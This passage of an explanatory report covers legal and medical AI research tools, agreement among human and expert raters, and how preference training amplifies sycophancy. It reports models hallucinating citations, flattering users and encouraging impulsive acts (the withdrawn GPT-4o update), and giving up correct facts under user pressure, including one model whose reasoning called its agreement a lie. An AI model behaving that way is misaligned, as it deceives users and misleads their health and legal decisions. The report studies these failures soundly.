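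Medical systems have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used 80,482 expert annotations to examine each stage of the process separately. When the software retrieved 16 passages per question, only 21.8% were relevant (28.1% for patients' questions and 15.5% for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam). Retrieving more passages helped only gradually and gave the model more irrelevant text. Retrieval sometimes made answers worse.

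The model may misread a document even when it has the right one. A judgment contains the losing side's arguments, descriptions of earlier rulings and sometimes laws that the court is about to strike down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage only described an announcement by the defendant. Thomson Reuters's other tool applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal.

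Then the model has to write an answer that stays within its sources. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In other answers it stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removed the reference that would have helped a lawyer find the mistake.

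### How often legal research tools were wrong

In a 2024 preprint, Magesh and colleagues tested the tools with 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the tools had failed.

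An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim, so even one that linked to a real case could be a hallucination. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

The table gives the results. A tool's percentages in the lower half can add up to more than 100% because one hallucination may have several causes.

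| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | over 1 in 6 |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

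Lexis+ AI's errors most often came from finding the wrong documents. When Westlaw's tool made errors, it had usually found useful documents but reasoned badly from them, so better search would have helped it less than Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI had the most carefully prepared library of the three, with guidance that more than 650 lawyers had written or edited. It still did not fully answer most questions, and it gave almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones.

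GPT-4, which had no library to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. This comparison favours retrieval, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, saying in a statement that appears in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. The Stanford team replied that Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI.

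In reply to the new results, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Those tests used hundreds of customers' questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. It also said that the study included types of question that the product rarely or never received. LexisNexis said that its data, too, suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study found, and cited hundreds of thousands of answers that its legal experts had rated for use in tuning the system.

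The objection about the questions is fair, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested, and a difficult test can settle that. The everyday rate is harder to establish because only the vendors know what customers ask. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate.

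### Newer tests

These results date from spring 2024, and both companies have since released new products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested three smaller companies' legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions that law firms had helped to write. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT 80%. Lawyers who worked without generative AI scored lower than all four.

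On these questions, a specialist library brought no clear gain in accuracy over ChatGPT, which had searched the open web. The legal tools did score six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, although only 14 questions did. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI allowed companies to withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate the industry's performance.

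Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems from two search methods and four language models, then tested them on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or false claim. The search method made a large difference even with the same library and model. When GPT-5 answered questions on data protection, 20% of its answers contained such a claim with a keyword search, compared with 36% with a search that compared meanings.

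A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. Only 1.5% of the keyword version's claims about data protection were unsupported or false, but its average answer made about 18 claims. If errors occur independently, about 24% of answers of that length will contain at least one, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues observed. Longer answers therefore give a lawyer more to check. Questions with a false premise were especially likely to produce errors, whereas the commercial tools in the earlier study had handled them better than other questions.

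A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises, supports retrieval more strongly. In the trial, 127 law students completed legal tasks with a retrieval tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model but no retrieval, or with no AI. Students who used the retrieval tool worked much faster than those without AI and had about as many hallucinations in their work as that group. Students who used o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced more hallucinations.

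Evidence on commercial medical tools is thinner. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians, and Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, quote its promise of answers "grounded in the latest research, complete with references". *Promise or Precaution* describes a test in which 11 clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but the comprehensiveness score was 73%. The study's authors did the rating themselves, and published evidence is easiest to find for common conditions.

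### Checking the citations

A citation lets the user verify an answer, but confirming that the source exists is not enough. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a lawyer used Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool to prepare a brief. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. The count depends on how many people use AI and how many get caught, so it cannot show whether the tools are becoming less accurate.

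Automatic checkers can do part of this work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could search and work in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%, so roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All five models struggled with the subtler errors, and GPT-5 needed an average of about 15 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that checkers and litigants without a subscription to a commercial legal database may be unable to open the case they need to check.

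## How far human raters and experts agree

Liu and colleagues could score their citation checkers because they had inserted the errors themselves. Most advice has no known correct answer to check it against, so developers train and test models on people's judgements of the advice.

### How developers collect ratings

Raters may be contractors with no special training or professionals in the field. They read a question and one or more answers, then record a judgement according to written instructions. Preference comparisons, in which raters choose the better answer, are fairly quick and don't require raters to agree on what "four out of five" means. But the labels used to train a reward model don't record whether a rater chose an answer because it was safer or because it was better written.

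Raters can instead mark each answer against written criteria, such as whether it tells the user to call an ambulance. The data then includes the reasons for each rating, but somebody has to write the criteria and decide how much each one counts. The work is also slow. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians took about 30 minutes to compare two medical answers against detailed criteria, and were paid $4 per comparison.

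When raters disagree, developers can average their scores, take the majority view, or use adjudication, in which another rater, often a senior one, decides. Averaging can produce a score that no rater gave.

### What feedback improved in InstructGPT

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on RLHF do not report how often raters agreed. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT does, so it is a useful example even though the model is long out of date.

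In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a team of about 40 contractors. Applicants took a screening test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those who passed received training, detailed instructions and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

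Training on the contractors' example answers and rankings helped. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers included invented information in 21% of cases and GPT-3's in 41%. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3. It did no better on tests of social bias, and it could still answer a question as if its false premise were true.

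Pairs of raters agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time (percent agreement). Random choices would match half the time, so these raters were a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A second group, which had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected for sensitivity and the ability to spot harm, but it did not evidently produce a more consistent group of raters.

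Agreement also depends on how close the answers are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project with similar methods, the researchers compared summaries themselves. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or the more persuasive researcher may have swayed the other.

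Ratings also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could prefer different answers at the two stages. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and the researchers accept that the contractors may have misread what some users wanted.

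### Physicians and HealthBench

Expertise should help when a contractor can't tell good medical advice from bad. The largest public test of this is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians and released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for judging the replies, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a statement and a number of points, which may be negative, and that the grader marks it as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries, typically using 12 per summary. It reports that about 85% of all the criteria applied to only one conversation each, and about 30% described something a good answer should avoid.

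OpenAI also checked how consistently physicians apply such criteria. Using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency properly, 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had only two graders.

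In the analysis, differences in how strictly physicians grade accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain little by dismissing harsh or lenient physicians. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet than others, accounted for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines the effect of the particular case with unexplained variation, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case.

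Some of this remainder must reflect real differences in quality, since a good answer meets a criterion that a poor one fails, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as inconsistency in physicians' judgements of particular cases. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of each part. With yes-or-no grades, the variance among physicians grading the same answer on the same criterion is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so these disagreements account for about 60% of it. After subtracting the criterion's share as well, a little over 20% is left for differences between answers.

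Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion only weakly predicted where physicians would disagree. Missing information was the best predictor. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Better-specified questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

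Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data cannot be used to separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary inconsistency. The inconsistency may be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read a breast biopsy with borderline abnormalities gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

In HealthBench, the language model GPT-4.1 does the routine grading. It agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another, so it can reasonably stand in for one more physician, but this doesn't show that either is right. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that physicians scoring final diagnoses in ER-Reason, a test based on emergency care, gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. It adds that developers now use written criteria to reward models during training as well as to test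 them, so disagreement over how to apply the criteria can affect what a model learns.

### Psychiatrists rating mental health advice

Jafari and colleagues studied mental health, a field with fewer objective checks. They wrote 90 invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected a reply to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them. The psychiatrists had a detailed description of every score and had spent 90 minutes together practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

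Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or random error. It is 1 if the raters agree on the score for every answer, and close to 0 if scores barely depend on the answer. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative alpha means it is worse.

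| Quality rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
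| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

Even on correctness, only about a fifth of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most on boundaries, or how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. On this measure, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

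Interviews afterwards explained much of this. Expert C gave a high score only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because the system can't know how isolated a user is or what help is within reach. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C gave great weight to culture and social setting. Expert B said that there is no objective test for a good response, and all three were uneasy about judging a single reply without knowing the patient or what happened next.

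Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are consistent professional philosophies and that averaging them misrepresents all three. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither one's standard. They doubt that adjudication would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view.

The evidence that experts disagree is strong for boundaries but weaker for the other qualities. ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, as these may well have been. Across all eight qualities, a typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. Disagreement was greatest for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least for ADHD, but the difference was only about 0.14 points. The study used three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that trained experts can disagree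 this much but not how often they do.

### Errors that raters share

The usual remedy for inconsistent raters is to hire more of them, which works well if their mistakes are independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority view of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Averaging ratings works much less well if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every rating equals the true quality of the answer plus an error with variance 1. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has an error variance of 1/*n*. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/*n*.

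| Number of raters | Error variance, independent errors | Error variance, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |

When raters' errors are correlated, going from five raters to 100 costs twenty times as much and lowers the variance only from 0.44 to 0.307. Adding more raters can't bring it below 0.3. To do that, the developer has to make the errors less correlated, for example by recruiting people with different training, or check answers against something other than opinion.

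Agreement statistics don't reveal errors that raters share. If every rater on a panel overrates answers that sound confident, they will agree with one another, and the data will look reliable. Quality control that removes raters who often dissent could make a shared error worse by excluding the few who noticed it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could be one source of shared error. A few contracting firms handle much of the rating work, and their staff may share schedules, pay and exposure to distressing material. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of comparisons came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply would be chosen 3 percentage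 points more often overall. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and later training could enlarge it.

Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than one of the same size from independent raters. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

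All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain concerns content moderators, whose work is related but different. They propose an audit to check whether raters' preferences drift during a shift or change after exposure to disturbing material. The most direct test needs records that only the companies hold, so for now the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it in preference data.

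### What written criteria and adjudication improve

Physicians can agree fairly well when the task is narrow. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen. The physicians worked without discussion or joint practice. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time.

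Percent agreement can overstate how well raters agree when one label is much more common, as James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*. Two people who each label a random 90% of answers as wrong will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The German physicians averaged 0.612, which is usually described as substantial, though James notes that such descriptions have no universal thresholds and that scores from different statistics are not always comparable.

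The same physicians agreed much less on how difficult each question was (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.208) than on correctness (0.598). Since the physicians and the questions were the same, the difference must come from what they were rating. They had a shared reference answer for judging correctness, but each relied on a personal sense of what is hard to judge difficulty.

Philipp and colleagues had two physicians rate each of a further 3,600 questions and added a third when the first two did not settle an answer's label. The third rating settled 91.6% of the unresolved answers. This high rate does not show strong agreement, because a third vote on a yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless somebody abstains. Adjudication gave the researchers a usable label, but a close vote is little evidence that the label is right.

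ProMedical combines several of these methods. Geng and colleagues, who work for a Chinese health technology company, gave each medical question its own criteria in three groups: essential content, desirable extras and safety violations. An answer with fewer safety violations always ranks above one with more, however helpful the other answer is. If two answers are equally safe, essential content decides the ranking, and extras count only if the answers are still tied.

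In one example, a couple who had lost a pregnancy asked about a prenatal test. One reply was warm and reassuring but claimed "15+ years" of experience reading such reports. Geng and colleagues suggest that ordinary raters might have preferred this reply for its confident tone, but it lost under the researchers' criteria because it posed as a clinician. A written rule can thus correct an error that most raters share, which averaging their ratings cannot do.

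AI models, not physicians, labeled most of the training data. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria for about 50,000 questions. Physicians corrected samples of 500 at a time, and the corrected samples served as examples for the next round. In the end, 96.4% of the criteria passed expert review. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria to the answers and matched human experts 93.2% of the time.

Ten physicians with at least five years' practice independently checked the answers to the 795 questions in the test set, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.88. This is far higher than the psychiatrists' agreement, although the tasks and statistics differ too much for an exact comparison.

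In 86.6% of test pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the ProMedical data picked the answer that ranked higher under the physicians' labels. It scored 64.3% before this training, and GPT-5 scored 76.4%. On safety criteria alone, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 65.6% to 87.4%. The paper's abstract reports gains of about this size for a model that answers questions, but the figures match the reward model's improvement at judging answers.

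The gain was smaller on an existing set of medical comparisons. A model trained with that set's original labels scored 80.5%, and one trained with labels based on ProMedical's criteria scored 81.9%. The score rose to 84.3% when the criteria drew on medical literature and the model processed them one at a time. Part of the larger gain on ProMedical's own test may therefore come from the model learning that test's style of criteria, since Geng and colleagues wrote the training and test criteria by the same process.

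Physicians' corrections also changed what the criteria rewarded. A relative of a woman with liver cancer had asked for advice, writing "If you are a doctor", and one reply began by explaining that it came from an AI. The first criteria, written by a model, treated this as a serious failure to play the doctor's part. A physician objected, and the revised criteria count the disclaimer as safe. Graders can now apply that rule consistently, but the people who write the criteria still have to decide whether every reply needs such a disclaimer, the question that divided Experts A and C.

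## How training on ratings magnifies the raters' errors

ProMedical's physicians could change a rule once they saw that it was wrong. But when raters share a mistaken preference and nobody notices, the reward model learns it along with their good judgement, and reinforcement learning then makes answers that satisfy it more common. A weak preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model.

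### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score, called the reward *r*, and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. The rater picks A 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Developers already have the raters' choices, so they use the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

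The next step trains the language model to score well without letting it move too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal for each prompt *x* as choosing the answer probabilities π that maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where *y* is an answer and π_base stands for the starting model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they separate. The number β is the strength of optimisation, since a larger β makes the penalty for moving away smaller. (Some papers attach β to the penalty itself, so that a larger value means weaker optimisation.)

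This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(β × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(β × reward), then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result, because the algorithm adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts at once and stops after a limited number of steps.

### From a slight preference to a strong tendency

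Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold. The starting model endorses this belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%. The raters like to see users supported, so the reward for endorsing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting. At β = 1, training multiplies the 20% by *e* (about 2.72), which gives 0.54, and leaves the 80% at 0.80. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the model endorses the belief 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.80) = 40% of the time.

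| Strength of optimisation, β | Endorsement if the reward favours endorsing by 1 | Endorsement if the reward favours correcting by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The procedure is the same in both columns, so optimisation helps when raters prefer the correction and does harm when they prefer the endorsement.

A reward gap of 1 means that raters pick the endorsing answer 73% of the time, which is a strong preference. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the gap is about 0.2, and at β = 1 the model's rate of endorsing the mistake rises from 20% to just 23%. But at β = 10 it reaches 65%, and at β = 20 it reaches 93%, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

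Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user says or implies, even when it is false. The same calculation applies to any other feature that raters overvalue, such as length or a confident tone.

### When training increases sycophancy

Real answers don't come in two kinds with one reward each. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a general condition. Let *g* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of endorsement is then

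Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so endorsement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. In words, training makes the model more sycophantic if the endorsing answers it might already have given have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the correcting ones.

Weak optimisation favours the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few very highly rated answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, earns 3. The average reward favours correction by 1 to 0.3. Starting again from 20%, endorsement falls to 17% under weak optimisation (β = 0.5) but rises to 58% under strong optimisation (β = 2). A developer who checked only the average reward, or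 only a lightly trained model, would expect endorsement to fall in both cases.

The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Training adds the most errors when that model already gives both true and false answers often. If the starting model endorses a false belief only once in 1,000 answers, a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 raises that to fewer than three in 1,000.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that endorse the user's belief. Raters may find such answers kinder even if they don't share the belief, or they may share the misconception and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when users rate answers to their own questions, because the rater then always shares the asker's beliefs. The researchers conjectured this but did not test it.

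One study tested whether reward models favour answers that endorse the user's view. It used factual questions in which the user had added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The size of the reward model, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, made little difference.

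Next, they checked whether the reward gap predicted behaviour. They had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

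The 30% to 40% figure is rough because different instructions produced the two sets of answers. The endorsing answers may also have sounded warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. Commercial developers use larger, private reward models that may do better. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, and for those prompts the theory predicts that training reduces sycophancy.

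### A penalty for agreement

The paper's proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀))

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among endorsing answers, and *m*₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the antibiotics example the penalty is 1, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves endorsement at 20%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the trained model least, so it should preserve most of the other benefits of the raters' feedback. It doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model had before this training.

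The proof assumes that software can tell when an answer endorses the user's view. But people often imply their views, and a reply can endorse a view by what it leaves out. If the detector misses some kinds of endorsement, optimisation will favour those kinds. Developers also have to know which prompts contain a false belief, because penalising agreement on every prompt would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

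### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters' preferences are not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models and later versions of the same models. It used multiple-choice questions to look for two behaviours in each one.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. This probably comes from the internet text used in pretraining, where experts' claims tend to be right.

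The other behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. Later versions abandoned correct answers more often, and the fully trained models abandoned more than half of them on the questions where they had been least sure. If the user instead suggested a wrong answer, later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. They followed the same suggestion on only 12% to 52% when it came with the original question.

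In the Tülu 3 models, this second behaviour was worst after supervised fine-tuning and then fell with preference training, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen example answers can therefore teach a model to give way before any rater has compared two replies, and preference training can either strengthen or weaken the behaviour, as the theory allows. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they do not show how larger models behave when they reason first.

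### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

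OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse.

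OpenAI published no reward values, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores correcting a false belief 1 point higher than endorsing it, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores correction 2 points lower. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total, the combined reward favours correction by 0.4, and at β = 2 training reduces endorsement from 20% to 10%. If they make up half, the combined reward favours endorsement by 0.5, and training raises endorsement from 20% to 40%. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training even if nobody's opinion changes.

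Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from those of hired contractors because users are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the strongest bias.

OpenAI's safeguards failed partly because they also relied on users' approval. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to earn their approval. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

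This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. The company later changed its training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which describes a reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in current models

Whether today's models appear less sycophantic depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used short questions from an older test, which checks whether a model mirrors the user's opinion, retracts a right answer when challenged or accepts a false premise. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at or near 0% for sycophancy. The researchers concluded that the test had become too easy for such models, not that sycophancy had gone.

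Results differ in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (September 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who is mistaken, confident and impossible to persuade. The simulated user reads each reply, picks from 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. A tested model "collapses" when it states the user's false claim as a general truth in its own voice. Hedging and partial concessions don't count.

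The test had 100 questions that contained a factual error and 100 requests for advice that were based on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model had collapsed.

| Model | Factual error, within 5 turns | Factual error, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
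| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The factual figures include between 2% and 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the correct fact in its first reply, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy. In the rest, the model first gave the correct fact and later gave in to the user. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for several turns, but gave in at turn 12. Its written reasoning at that turn described agreement as a lie.

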